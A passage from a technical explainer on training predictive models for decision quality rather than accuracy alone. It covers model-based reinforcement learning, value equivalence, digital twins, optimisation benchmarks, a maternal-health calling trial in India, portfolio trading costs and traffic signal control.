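Such errors are easy to make. If the second machine ran for 1,000 days, with a repair after every breakdown, there would be a 41% chance of it breaking down at most once. Its estimated breakdown probability would then be 0.001 or less.

### Steering back on course

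Long horizons don't always magnify errors this much. Let $x_t$ be a boat's distance from its course, $u_t$ the correction by the helmsman, and $w_t$ a random push from the wind, so that

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t + w_t .$$

The helmsman wants to minimise the long-run average of $x_t^2 + u_t^2$. This is a linear system with a quadratic cost, a standard problem in control theory. He estimates $a$ from past voyages and steers as if the estimate were exact, which control theorists call certainty equivalence.

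If $a$ is really 1, the best rule is to correct 62% of the deviation at each step. The average cost is then 1.618 times the variance of the wind. With an estimate of 1.1, he corrects 70% and the cost is 1.639. With an estimate of 1.2, he corrects 79% and the cost is 1.702. Doubling the error in $a$ quadruples the excess cost, from 0.021 to 0.084.

Mania, Tu and Recht prove in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) that this holds for systems with many dimensions. If the model's parameters are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the excess cost is at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$. The estimation error typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ with $N$ observations, so the excess cost shrinks as $1/N$. As with the newsvendor's order, the cost is flat around the best rule. The helmsman can also correct the boat's position at every step, so the effect of a past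 mistake fades, unlike the effect of breaking a machine.

The theorem applies only when the error is small enough. Suppose $a$ is really 2, so that any deviation doubles at each step unless the helmsman acts, but he estimates it as 1.4. His correction is then 98.6% of the current deviation. Since the deviation would otherwise double to 200%, 101.4% remains at the next step. The boat drifts ever further off course, and the average cost grows without limit.

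Mania and colleagues compare certainty equivalence, which treats the model as true, with Dean and colleagues' robust controller, which allows for model errors when choosing a rule. The robust controller's guarantee covers larger errors, but its bound on excess cost is proportional to the model error $\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon^2$. Certainty equivalence is therefore better when the model is good, and the robust controller is safer when the model is only moderately good. Both can use a model fitted in the ordinary way, so a poor model may call for a more careful planner rather than a different way of training.

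### Where the data run out

The simulation lemma assumed an error of at most 0.001 in every state. Training doesn't provide that, because it only reduces the average error over the recorded data. The error needs to be small in the states that the planner's policy reaches. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma in which the error is averaged over the states and actions that occur when the policy is run inside the model.

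The actions a planner chooses can be very different from the recorded ones. Suppose a machine's owner has run it at normal speed on 99% of days, earning 0.5 a day, and it never broke down on those days. On the other 1% she ran it at full speed and earned 1, but the true probability of a permanent breakdown on such a day is 0.1. She replaced the machine after any breakdown. A model that predicts no breakdowns has an average error of only 0.001 on her records. A planner using this model runs the machine at full speed every day and predicts a return of 100. The true return is 9.2, while normal speed would have earned 50.

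She loses 40.8, about twice the lemma's bound for an error of 0.001 in every state, because her error at full speed is 0.1. More days at normal speed wouldn't help. In 1,000 days of records, only about 10 are at full speed, and there is a 35% chance that the machine survived all of them.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, express the problem with a coverage constant $\kappa$. If no relevant policy visits any state-action pair more than $\kappa$ times as often as that pair appears in the data, the error in a policy's value is at most $\kappa$ times a bound based on the model's average error on the data. For the owner, $\kappa$ is about 100. If a situation never appears in the data, there is no guarantee.

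Because of the optimiser's curse, a planner also tends to choose actions that exploit these gaps, which researchers call simulator exploitation or model exploitation. The effect is worse over many steps because a policy can return to the same error every day. Dann and colleagues observe that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on a single transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly.

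The simplest remedy is to try the new policy, record what happens and fit the model again. Data from a few breakdowns at full speed would correct the owner's model, which could still be trained only for accuracy. When trying the policy is too dangerous or expensive, the planner can subtract a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the model is uncertain. This makes the planner less likely to choose policies that the data doesn't cover, but it may also rule out a good policy that nobody has tried.

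Dann and colleagues instead treat training as a game. One player chooses the model $\hat{M}$, and the other looks for the policy whose value in the model is furthest from its value in the real world $M$:

$$\min_{\hat{M}} \max_{\pi} \; \big| V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat{M}) \big| .$$

To find such policies, they train an agent whose reward at each step is the model's prediction error there, and collect more data in the states it visits. The theorem shows only that the agent's best return, times a constant, is an upper bound on the gap, which is weaker than the duality the paper describes. A policy that encounters many large errors may still have an accurate predicted value if the errors cancel or don't affect the reward. In experiments on simulated control tasks, the method reduced prediction error in strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. It needs real transitions from those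 regions, so the owner would still have to run her machine at full speed.

### Objective mismatch

A limited model remains a problem even with better data. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, an agent's model is nearly always misspecified. The overview gives the example of a model that predicts camera images. If its capacity is limited, it may learn to predict the background rather than a small moving object that matters more for control, because predicting the background reduces squared error more.

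Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this conflict in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. The model is trained to maximise the likelihood of the next observed state, but the planner uses it to maximise reward. To test how closely likelihood and reward are related, they trained 1,000 models for balancing a pole on a moving cart and 2,400 for making a simulated "half cheetah" run, then compared each model's likelihood with the reward of a planner that used it.

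The relationship between a model's likelihood and the agent's reward depended on the data used to measure the likelihood. On recordings of expert performance, a higher likelihood tended to go with a higher reward, though with a lot of scatter. On points spread over all possible states, there was no clear trend. The lack of a trend is partly due to coverage and not the training objective, since the models had learned from the agent's own experience, which overlapped little with those points.

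A second experiment tested the cart planner after every pass of training. For the models that predicted a distribution, reward peaked at a very different time from when validation error was lowest. Reward eventually declined while validation error was still slowly improving. Using reward to decide when to stop training, as MSE-r uses regret, would avoid this decline, but it requires repeated trials on the real system.

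In the third experiment, Lambert and colleagues attacked a cart model with a reward of 176. They searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. This proves that two models with nearly equal likelihood can lead to very different behaviour, but not how often ordinary training produces the worse one, because the researchers searched for it deliberately.

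Giving more weight to transitions close to the best trajectory helped the planner learn the cart task from less data, but the method requires knowing that trajectory in advance. Performance dropped when the training data lay too close to the best trajectory, because the model became unreliable once the cart strayed from it.

These were early experiments on two simulated tasks. By 2023, researchers had proposed several families of solutions, which Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) survey in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. For example, *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) trains the model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the expected return. The model learns to produce transitions that a classifier can't tell from real ones, and the policy learns to avoid states where the classifier can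 still tell them apart. This method performed competitively with earlier model-based methods, and better on some tasks that require a lot of exploration.

### Models that only get the values right

Grimm and colleagues start from what a planner does with its model. Many planning algorithms repeatedly apply the Bellman operator, which takes a guess $v$ at the value of each state and returns an updated guess:

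$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r + \gamma\, v(s') \,\big].$$

The expectation is over the action that policy $\pi$ takes in state $s$ and the state $s'$ that follows. A planner of this kind uses the transition probabilities only to compute this expectation. Grimm and colleagues therefore call two models value equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of functions $v$, if they give the same $\mathcal{T}_\pi v$ for every policy and function in those sets.

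Suppose the owner's machine has broken down and she can send it for repair. It comes back as good as new with probability 0.2, usable with probability 0.5 and useless with probability 0.3. The expected returns in these cases, discounted to today, are 90, 60 and 0, so the repair is worth 48. A model in which the machine comes back usable with probability 0.8 and useless with probability 0.2 also gives 48. If the planner uses only these values, the two models are interchangeable.

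Now suppose the owner's model class is too small. Its only parameter is the probability that the machine comes back usable, and the remaining probability is split equally between the other two outcomes. (Grimm and colleagues use a class of this kind in one of their proofs.) Maximum likelihood sets the parameter to the observed frequency of 50%, which gives the repair a value of 52.5. If a replacement machine is worth 50 after subtracting its price, the owner wrongly chooses the repair and loses 2. Setting the parameter to 20% makes the model much less accurate but gives the repair its correct value of 48.

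| Model | As good as new | Usable | Useless | Value of repair | Value if she wants to sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 20% | 50% | 30% | 48 | 18 |
| Maximum likelihood | 25% | 50% | 25% | 52.5 | 22.5 |
| Value equivalent | 40% | 20% | 40% | 48 | 36 |

With a second parameter, maximum likelihood would recover the true probabilities and the right value, just as the quadratic curve did for the driver.

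Nobody knows in advance which values the planner will use, since they emerge during planning. Grimm and colleagues tried choosing them in two ways, using either the true value functions of randomly generated policies or functions that the agent itself could represent, such as small neural networks. On a navigation game, a catching game and the cart task, the resulting models led to better policies than maximum likelihood did, especially when the models were small. The first choice gives the method information about the environment that maximum likelihood did not receive, but value equivalence mostly led to better policies with the second choice too, which is the fairer comparison.

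Grimm and colleagues also argue that the principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model in Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games. They present this as a reinterpretation that leaves out many details. It is not a controlled test of how well MuZero would have played with a model trained to predict the next position.

### When the goal changes

The last column of the table shows the weakness of a model that only gets certain values right. Suppose the owner decides to sell. A buyer will pay 90 for a machine that is as good as new and nothing for any other, or she can sell it unrepaired for 30. Repairing it first now has an expected value of 18. The maximum likelihood model puts this value at 22.5, so she correctly sells the machine as it is. The value-equivalent model puts it at 36, so she repairs the machine, for an expected loss of 12 compared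 with selling it unrepaired.

Requiring the model to be right for both goals would rule out every model in her one-parameter class, because only the true probabilities for the three outcomes give both 48 and 18, and the class doesn't contain them. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that fewer models qualify as the sets of policies and functions grow, and that only the true model qualifies when the sets include all policies and all functions. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) draws on an implication of this result, that an agent concerned with fewer policies and values has more, and possibly simpler, models to choose from.

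An agent that will face many goals has reason to use a general predictive model. If a model reproduces the probabilities of whole sequences of states under every policy, it gives the right return for any reward that depends on those sequences, including rewards nobody had thought of during training. Dann and colleagues discuss this standard but consider it infeasible in large state spaces. When a model's capacity is limited, they would rather make it accurate on the states that relevant policies visit. They also warn against the opposite extreme, a model that gets only the value of the best policy right, because a small change in the environment could make another action best and the model would provide no information about that action.

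According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), objective mismatch is often acceptable when the agent has a single task, because the model only needs to fit the states the agent usually visits. The mismatch becomes critical when the environment changes and the agent has to visit other states.

So the choice depends on how much the model's uses will vary. Squared error suited the driver whose alternative changed daily, and a general model is similarly safer when the goals vary, if it has enough capacity.

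### Digital twins for choosing between plans

A digital twin is a virtual model of a particular real system, such as a patient or a power plant. A doctor might simulate several treatment plans on a patient's twin and pick one based on the predicted course of the disease. In *DT²*, Amad and van der Schaar (2026) propose training the twin to rank the plans correctly as well as to predict accurately.

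They first prove that if the twin's model class doesn't contain the truth, the model with the lowest prediction loss will rank some pair of policies wrongly under some reward. To prove this, they take an event whose probability the model gets wrong and compare a bet on it with a guaranteed payoff set between the true and predicted probabilities. Cameron and colleagues used a similar construction for products of forecasts. But the argument works for any model with a wrong probability, including one trained on decisions, so by itself it is no reason to change the training goal. They give a reason in a second theorem, which shows that if the class contains a model closer to the truth about that event, there is a decision for which that model ranks the policies correctly and the model with the lowest prediction loss doesn't.

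One of their examples is simple enough to check by hand. An action $a$ changes the state by $a - a^3$ plus noise, but the model assumes a change of $\beta a$. The recorded actions are spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5. With unlimited data, least squares gives

$$\beta = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[a^4]}{\mathbb{E}[a^2]} = 1 - 1.35 = -0.35 .$$

Each candidate policy repeats one action, either −0.58, 0 or 0.58, and the goal is a high state. The best action is 0.58, which raises the state by 0.385 per step, but the fitted model ranks it last. Training the model on the ranking gives a positive slope and the right order. Adding a cubic term to the model would also give the right order. So would fitting the straight line by least squares to only the recorded actions between −0.58 and 0.58, where the slope is about 0.8.

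On real problems the true ranking is unknown. Amad and van der Schaar estimate each policy's value directly from the recorded data, using a method called fitted Q-evaluation, which learns the long-run return of each action without simulating the system. They then minimise a mixture of two losses:

$$(1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{ranking}} .$$

The ranking loss is a smoothed version of Kendall's rank correlation, the measure that Falezza used for battery trading. It gives little weight to pairs of policies with nearly equal estimated values, because putting them in the wrong order does little harm.

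The experiments used six simulated control tasks and five types of neural network, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and six candidate policies per task. Average regret fell by 54%, from 4.08 to 1.88, while the mean squared error of the predictions rose by 17%. These networks were flexible enough that they might have been able to represent the true dynamics, so the gain isn't limited to deliberately restricted models. With finite data and imperfect training, however, even a flexible network can learn dynamics far from the true ones.

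The value estimates used for training were already good at choosing policies. In three of the six tasks, picking the policy with the highest estimate led to lower regret than the best decision-targeted twin, though two of the differences were tiny. Someone who only wants to pick a policy may therefore not need a twin. Amad and van der Schaar argue for a twin because people can inspect its simulations, reject implausible ones and weigh considerations that the reward leaves out. They keep prediction accuracy in the loss for the same reason. The twin can inherit errors from the estimates, which are least reliable for policies that the data cover poorly.

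They also simulated cancer treatment with five plans that combined chemotherapy and radiotherapy in different ways. Regret fell from 59.6 to 27.0, while squared error rose by only 2%. On 11 policies that the twin had not seen in training, regret fell from 95.9 to 49.3, each with a standard error of about 18. These policies still had to meet the same goal, a fixed balance between shrinking the tumour and limiting side effects. A patient who minds the side effects more would need a different ranking, and the experiment did not test whether the twin could provide it. All of these results come from simulation, unlike those of the randomised trial in maternal health described in the next section.

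## Results from benchmarks and field trials

In theory, separate training should do worse when the model class is too small and there is plenty of data, and about as well or better when the class is right. Benchmark studies can check this by running many training methods on the same problems and comparing their regret. They use simulated or recorded data, where researchers usually know how well every decision would have turned out. Field trials are needed to show what happens when people act on the decisions.

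### Bending the true relationship

Tang and Khalil (2022), in *PyEPO*, present a software library for decision-focused training and test it on three simulated problems. These are finding the shortest path across a grid with 40 road segments, choosing among 32 items under two capacity limits, and planning a round trip through 20 cities. In the first two problems, each unknown cost or value is

$$\left[\left(\frac{s+3}{3.5}\right)^{d} + 1\right]\varepsilon ,$$

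where $s$ is a weighted sum of the features, $d$ is the degree of the curve and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Without noise, as $s$ goes from −0.7 to 0 to 0.7, the cost rises evenly from 1.66 to 1.86 to 2.06 if $d$ is 1. If $d$ is 6, it goes from 1.08 to 1.40 to 2.40. A linear model is therefore well-specified at degree 1 and increasingly misspecified at higher degrees.

The costs either have no noise or are each multiplied by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5. Since that number averages 1, the noise makes individual costs harder to predict but leaves the conditional mean unchanged. Researchers can therefore separate the effects of randomness from those of misspecification, which is rarely possible with real data. However, Tang and Khalil measure hindsight regret, as most benchmarks do, so even predicting the exact conditional mean would score above zero when there is noise.

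Tang and Khalil tested degrees of 1, 2, 4 and 6 with training sets of 100, 1,000 and 5,000 cases, repeating each experiment ten times. All the decision-focused methods, including SPO+ and PFYL, trained a linear model. PFYL smooths the optimiser by adding random noise to the predicted costs, and learns from past optimal decisions. For separate training, Tang and Khalil used linear regression, a random forest, and Auto-Sklearn, which automatically chooses and tunes a model for low squared error.

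Linear regression did about as well as SPO+ and PFYL at low degrees but fell behind at high degrees. The random forest performed well at high degrees but needed a lot of data. With 5,000 cases, it had the lowest regret in many settings. We would expect this pattern from the theory.

Tang and Khalil nevertheless conclude that the two-stage method makes worse decisions than SPO+ even after successful model selection and tuning. That conclusion rests on Auto-Sklearn, which could choose among five kinds of model, but not linear regression, the one class that was exactly right at degree 1. Tang and Khalil tuned SPO+ and PFYL but left the random forest on its default settings, and the forest still came first in many of the experiments with 5,000 cases. SPO+ and PFYL might also have improved, though, with a more flexible model than a linear one.

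SPO+ and PFYL made larger prediction errors than separate training, mostly because their predictions were on the wrong scale, an error that doesn't change the decision. Adding squared error to the loss brought their accuracy close to that of linear regression and had little effect on regret. In these problems, at least, a system that also has to report realistic travel times could do so with little loss of decision quality.

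In another test, a neural network used maps from the video game *Warcraft* to predict the time needed to cross each square. Separate training, SPO+ and PFYL all led to routes of similar quality. Tang and Khalil conclude that this problem may not need decision-focused training. A likely reason is that the maps show the terrain, so a capable network can predict the crossing times closely. If so, the 2018 concession would apply here.

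### Eleven methods on seven problems

*Rethinking and Benchmarking Predict-then-Optimize Paradigm for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Geng, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) compared separate training with ten decision-focused methods. Every method trained the same small neural network, with two layers of 32 units, so differences in regret come from the training. The table shows hindsight regret as a percentage of the best possible result, except for the portfolio problem, where it is an absolute number. Some methods could not handle every problem.

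| Problem | Separate training | SPO+ | Best decision-focused method | Decision-focused methods that beat separate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, synthetic data | 6.60 | 6.22 | 6.03 | 4 of 10 |
| Knapsack, energy data | 8.73 | 8.29 | 8.01 | 4 of 10 |
| Scheduling by energy price | 1.79 | 1.51 | 1.51 | 5 of 9 |
| Budget allocation | 20.33 | 5.56 | 5.56 | 5 of 9 |
| Picking the top items | 0.11 | 160.41 | 0.17 | 0 of 9 |
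| Matching papers | 92.96 | 93.33 | 91.04 | 9 of 10 |
| Portfolio | 0.243 | 0.245 | 0.160 | 2 of 10 |

Separate training with squared error lost to the best decision-focused method on six of the seven problems. But it won 38 of the 67 comparisons with individual decision-focused methods, so someone who picked one of those methods at random would more often than not have done worse than with separate training. The best-method results also overstate how well those methods perform, as in the optimiser's curse, because each result is the lowest of nine or ten scores on the test data, and some of those scores are low by luck. The table has no margins of error, so it is hard to say how large the overstatement is.

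No method won on every problem. The two most reliable methods each beat separate training on five problems. One learns to rank a stored list of feasible decisions, and the other learns an approximation to the decision loss and then trains on that approximation. SPO+ beat separate training on four problems.

Separate training lost badly only on budget allocation, where its regret was nearly four times that of SPO+. This task is a version of the advertising problem from the 2018 experiments, in which a random forest trained for accuracy tied with the best decision-focused network. Geng and colleagues tested only the small neural network, so their result doesn't show whether a better predictor would have closed the gap again.

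In the problem of picking the top items, each item's value is a cubic function of one feature, with no noise. A small neural network can approximate such a curve closely, and separate training came within 0.11% of the optimum. SPO+ and one other method both had a regret of 160.408%. A regret above 100% means that the chosen items had a negative total value. Two different losses are unlikely to produce the same score to three decimal places unless training failed in the same way for both, so these scores are weak evidence about the quality of the losses.

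Matching papers by predicted citations is at the other extreme. Every method missed more than 90% of the possible value, so none of the predictors was close to perfect. The best decision-focused method captured 9.0% of the value, 27% more than the 7.0% captured by separate training.

Geng and colleagues kept the version of each network with the lowest regret on validation data, even when they trained the prediction model separately. Their two-stage method is therefore closer to MSE-r, the compromise that trains on squared error and selects by regret. A pipeline that didn't use regret at all might have done worse.

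Separate training was much faster. In the scheduling problem, a pass through the data with SPO+ took about 270 times as long.

Geng and colleagues also trained models for a knapsack with a capacity of 30 and tested them at capacities of 60, 90 and 120. The options therefore changed after training, as with the driver's roadworks. Separate training and some decision-focused methods still performed well, while other decision-focused methods got worse. SPO+ improved, but relative regret tends to fall as capacity grows, so the task may have become easier.

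These two benchmarks predate newer losses such as LAVA and WISE. The survey by Mandi and colleagues compares eleven methods on seven problems of its own. In all three, the unknown quantities appear only in the objective, so none covers uncertain constraints.

Geng and colleagues added one industrial dataset, from a platform that advertises loans and chooses a combination of channels for each user. Nobody can observe how a user would have responded to a different combination, so they couldn't compute regret. Instead, they compared users whose recorded combination matched the model's recommendation with the other users. The matching users took up the offer more often, by 6.9 percentage points with separate training and 13.5 points with the best decision-focused method. Unless the platform had assigned the combinations at random, part of that gap could come from differences between the users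 who received each combination. The best method here had been one of the worst on the knapsack problems, with a regret of 31.9% on the synthetic data.

### Phone calls to mothers in India

A randomised trial avoids the problem of unobserved outcomes by assigning similar people to different methods. The Indian charity ARMMAN, which sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers, provides a setting for such a trial. About 22% of the women drop out within three months, and health workers can phone a limited number each week to encourage them to keep listening. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes five years of work on deciding whom to call.

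Their system treats a mother as engaged in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. A neural network uses details such as her age, education and income to predict her chance of being engaged next week in four cases, defined by whether she is engaged now and whether she gets a call. The optimiser then computes a priority score for each mother called the Whittle index, which is the smallest reward for not calling her that would make the planner indifferent between calling and not calling. The mothers with the highest scores get the calls.

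Accuracy can be a poor guide to this choice, because predictions with the same squared error can lead to different decisions. Suppose one mother has a 90% chance of listening next week with a call and 88% without, while another has 50% and 30%. Looking only one week ahead, the call should go to the second mother, because it raises her chance by 20 points instead of 2. If the network overestimates both of her probabilities by 10 points, the predicted benefit is still 20 points. If it underestimates her chance with a call by 10 points and overestimates her chance without one by 10 points, the predicted benefit falls to zero and the call goes to the first mother.

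The trial compared two training goals for the same network. The two-stage version learned to give high probability to mothers' recorded behaviour, while the decision-focused version learned to maximise an estimate of how much mothers would have listened under the schedule based on its predictions.

The researchers divided 9,000 mothers into three groups of 3,000. One group got no live calls. In the other two, health workers made 300 calls a week per group for six weeks, using a different method in each to choose whom to call. The outcome was the cumulative number of engagement drops. A mother who listened at the start but not in the next four weeks adds four to the total.

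The group without calls had 1,765 drops. Decision-focused training prevented 560 of these, or about 31%, and two-stage training prevented 181, or about 10%. (One sentence in the chapter could mean that decision-focused training prevented 560 more drops than two-stage training, but its total would then be 741, or 42%, which contradicts the stated 31%.) Health workers made 1,800 calls under each method, so decision-focused training prevented about one drop for every 3 calls and two-stage training about one for every 10. Because the number of calls was the same, the difference, if real, took no more of the health workers' time.

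The 2026 chapter gives no significance test for the comparison between decision-focused and two-stage training, so it is hard to say whether the difference is real. It does give one for an earlier pilot with 23,003 mothers, in which a regression found that calls chosen by a two-stage system reduced drops by 0.082 per mother compared with no calls (p = 0.044). That implies a standard error of about 0.041 for groups of roughly 7,700. If listening varied as much from mother to mother in the later trial, the standard error for a difference between two groups of 3,000 would be about 195 drops. The 560 drops prevented by decision-focused training would then be 2.9 standard errors from zero, the 181 prevented by two-stage training 0.9, and the gap of 379 between them 1.9. This rough calculation suggests fairly strong evidence that the decision-focused calls worked and borderline evidence that they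 worked better than the two-stage ones.

The pilot is also a reason not to take the 10% as typical of two-stage training, since a two-stage pipeline was evidently capable of much more there. It cut drops by 32% compared with no calls, about as much as decision-focused training did in the later trial. According to *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (2023), it did so with only 125 calls a week, in a much larger group. In the same pilot, calling mothers in order of registration cut drops by just 5.2%. The two studies can't be compared directly because they involved different mothers at different times.

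The people who developed the methods also ran the trial, together with the charity. Milind Tambe, who wrote the 2018 argument with two others, co-wrote both the chapter and the original report, *Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Maternal and Child Health* (Verma, Mate and colleagues, 2023). The phone system records listening automatically, which leaves less room for bias than a subjective outcome would. But an independent team would have more reason than the developers to make the two-stage version as good as possible, so a replication by one would be valuable.

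The 2023 report attributes the result to decision-focused training making predictions more accurate for the mothers who matter most to the final decision. This fits the fourth premise of the 2018 argument, that when a model is trained separately, its errors fall without regard to the decision. But the trial couldn't show why the two-stage network did worse. The network may have been too small, or it may have had too few records of mothers who received calls. A different model trained for accuracy, or one trained to predict the benefit of a call directly, might have narrowed the gap. The trial is evidence that the training goal can matter when predictions are imperfect, as they surely are when they rest on a mother's age and income. It doesn't show how accurate predictions would have to be before the training goal stopped mattering.

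A later study tested whether the calls improved health as well as listening. Interviewers who didn't know which mothers had received calls questioned 1,554 mothers roughly three months after their due dates. Among mothers called under the decision-focused system, 30.6% were still taking calcium pills, compared with 24.4% of similar mothers without calls (p = 0.041). For iron pills, the figures were 28.3% and 23.4% (p = 0.098). The chapter reports this difference as significant, although it misses the usual 5% threshold. The study had no two-stage group, so it supports making the calls but not any particular way of training the predictor.

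### Poor forecasts and good portfolios

Wang, Loke and Zuo (2026), in *Autocorrelated Optimize-via-Estimate*, measured both accuracy and regret. In their problem, an investor chooses a portfolio and pays trading costs, which are lower when the shares' trading volume is higher. She knows the expected returns but not the next period's volume, which depends on past volumes.

The conditional mean isn't enough here, because the cost of a trade is proportional to $e^{-y}$, where $y$ is the logarithm of the volume. If $y$ is equally likely to be −1 or 1, its mean is 0, and an optimiser that uses the mean computes a cost factor of $e^0 = 1$, but the true average is $(e + e^{-1})/2 = 1.54$. An exact forecast of the mean therefore makes trading look about 35% cheaper than it is.

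Wang and colleagues tested four machine learning models that output a single forecast. Two were recurrent neural networks, which process past volumes in sequence, and two combined many decision trees. One of the recurrent networks was an LSTM, a type with a longer memory. For the tree models, they also tried a version that turns the model's output into several weighted scenarios and minimises the average cost over them. Another method fitted a standard time-series model by maximum likelihood and minimised the expected cost under the fitted distribution. All these methods use separate training. The regret below is relative to an oracle, which in the simulations is given the process that generates the volumes.

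| Method | Squared error, 10 simulated stocks | Regret | Squared error, 4 real stocks | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-series model, expected cost | 59.56 | 0.41% | 0.53 | 0.02% |
| Recurrent network, single forecast | 20.86 | 16.95% | 0.25 | 0.04% |
| LSTM, single forecast | 21.99 | 10.55% | 0.23 | 0.03% |
| Random forest, single forecast | 26.96 | 17.15% | 0.44 | 1.89% |
| Random forest, scenarios | 26.96 | 5.33% | 0.44 | 0.02% |
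| Boosted trees, single forecast | 30.50 | 28.81% | 1.36 | 327.82% |
| Boosted trees, scenarios | 30.50 | 17.15% | 1.36 | 1.94% |

With ten simulated stocks, the time-series model had almost three times the squared error of the most accurate network but about one-fortieth of its regret. Wang and colleagues take this as further evidence that accuracy and decision quality are misaligned. With two and five stocks, however, the time-series model had both the lowest error and the lowest regret of the methods in the table. Its accuracy fell with ten stocks because such models are hard to estimate when they have many parameters.

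The scoring of the simulated decisions also favours the time-series model. It averages the cost over all the volumes that the process can produce, regardless of the recent past. A network that correctly predicted an unusually busy period would recommend trading more and get a worse score for it. Squared error, by contrast, measures how well a model predicts the next period, so some of the mismatch between accuracy and regret comes from the way the test is scored.

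When decisions for the real stocks were scored on the actual volumes of the next two weeks, the mismatch between accuracy and regret nearly disappeared. The LSTM was the most accurate model, and its regret was within 0.01 percentage points of the lowest. The boosted trees were the least accurate model and did worst by far when used for a single forecast.

The clearest comparison in the table is between the two versions of each tree model, because their forecasting errors are identical. Replacing a single forecast with scenarios cut the random forest's regret from 17.15% to 5.33% on simulated stocks and from 1.89% to 0.02% on real ones. The improvement came from no longer treating an uncertain volume as known in the optimisation, and it did not require training the predictor on decisions.

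Wang and colleagues also proposed a method that averages over the plausible parameters of the time-series model instead of relying on a single estimate. It had the lowest regret in the simulations with a correct model, 0.08% for ten stocks. When they made the time-series model slightly wrong, both their method and ordinary maximum likelihood still led to much lower regret than the machine learning models. They did not test decision-focused training, so we can't tell whether it would have done better. Their two-stage method made nearly optimal decisions with a forecast that was far from perfect, but in simulations where its time-series model was correct or only slightly wrong.

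### A perfect forecast that didn't shorten queues

In *When Better Traffic Forecasts Fail to Improve Signal Control*, a preprint from October, Long, Lei and colleagues (2026) gave a traffic-light controller exact data on future traffic and found no clear improvement. They reconstructed traffic at nine junctions in the Chinese city of Xuancheng from 29 days of records and simulated the morning rush hour on seven test days.

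Every 30 seconds, the controller simulates the next minute under each possible combination of signals and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. The experiment tested it with no information about future arrivals, with a realistic forecast, and with an oracle that supplied every vehicle's departure time. The realistic forecast had about 4% less error than a historical average.

| Controller | Time vehicles spent queuing, in vehicle-seconds | Share of road-time near capacity |
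|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 1,069,814 | 13.63% |
| Simple rule based on current queues | 851,685 | 9.59% |
| Planner without future arrivals | 851,022 | 10.37% |
| Planner with realistic forecast | 902,821 | 10.33% |
| Planner with oracle | 879,866 | 9.97% |

Compared with planning without future arrivals, the forecast lengthened queues by 6.1% and the oracle lengthened them by 3.4%. With only seven test days, both results are uncertain. The 95% interval for the oracle runs from 7.2% longer queues to 3.1% shorter ones. Long and colleagues therefore report only that they saw no stable benefit from forecasts, and don't claim that forecasts harm traffic control.

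One reason is that the available signal settings all had the same effect at seven of the nine junctions, so even a perfect forecast could not have changed the outcome there.

A second reason is that the planner's model of the junctions was wrong. When vehicles going in different directions competed for the same green light, the model divided it among them in proportion, while the simulator let them through in order of arrival. The oracle also included the times when vehicles set off but not when they would reach the area. Long and colleagues suggest that better information can make a planner act more aggressively on a faulty model, though they didn't isolate this effect. The planner's cost function penalised nearly full roads as well as queues, so the oracle may have traded longer queues for fewer nearly full roads. It reduced the share of road-time near capacity by 3.8%, but that result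 is also uncertain.

A test on an artificial junction, with a burst of traffic about to arrive from one direction, checked whether the planner could use a forecast at all. Knowing the future traffic reduced the planner's own predicted cost by 61.5%. The software worked, but such opportunities to benefit from a forecast were rare in the real traffic.

The study illustrates why the first premise of the 2018 argument needs Abolghasemi's condition that the optimisation problem be correct. Long and colleagues tried neither decision-focused training nor a corrected planner. Decision-focused training might have helped by distorting the forecast in ways that offset the planner's mistakes. But it could not have helped at the seven junctions where there was no choice to make, and at the other two, correcting the planner's model of the queues would have been more direct.
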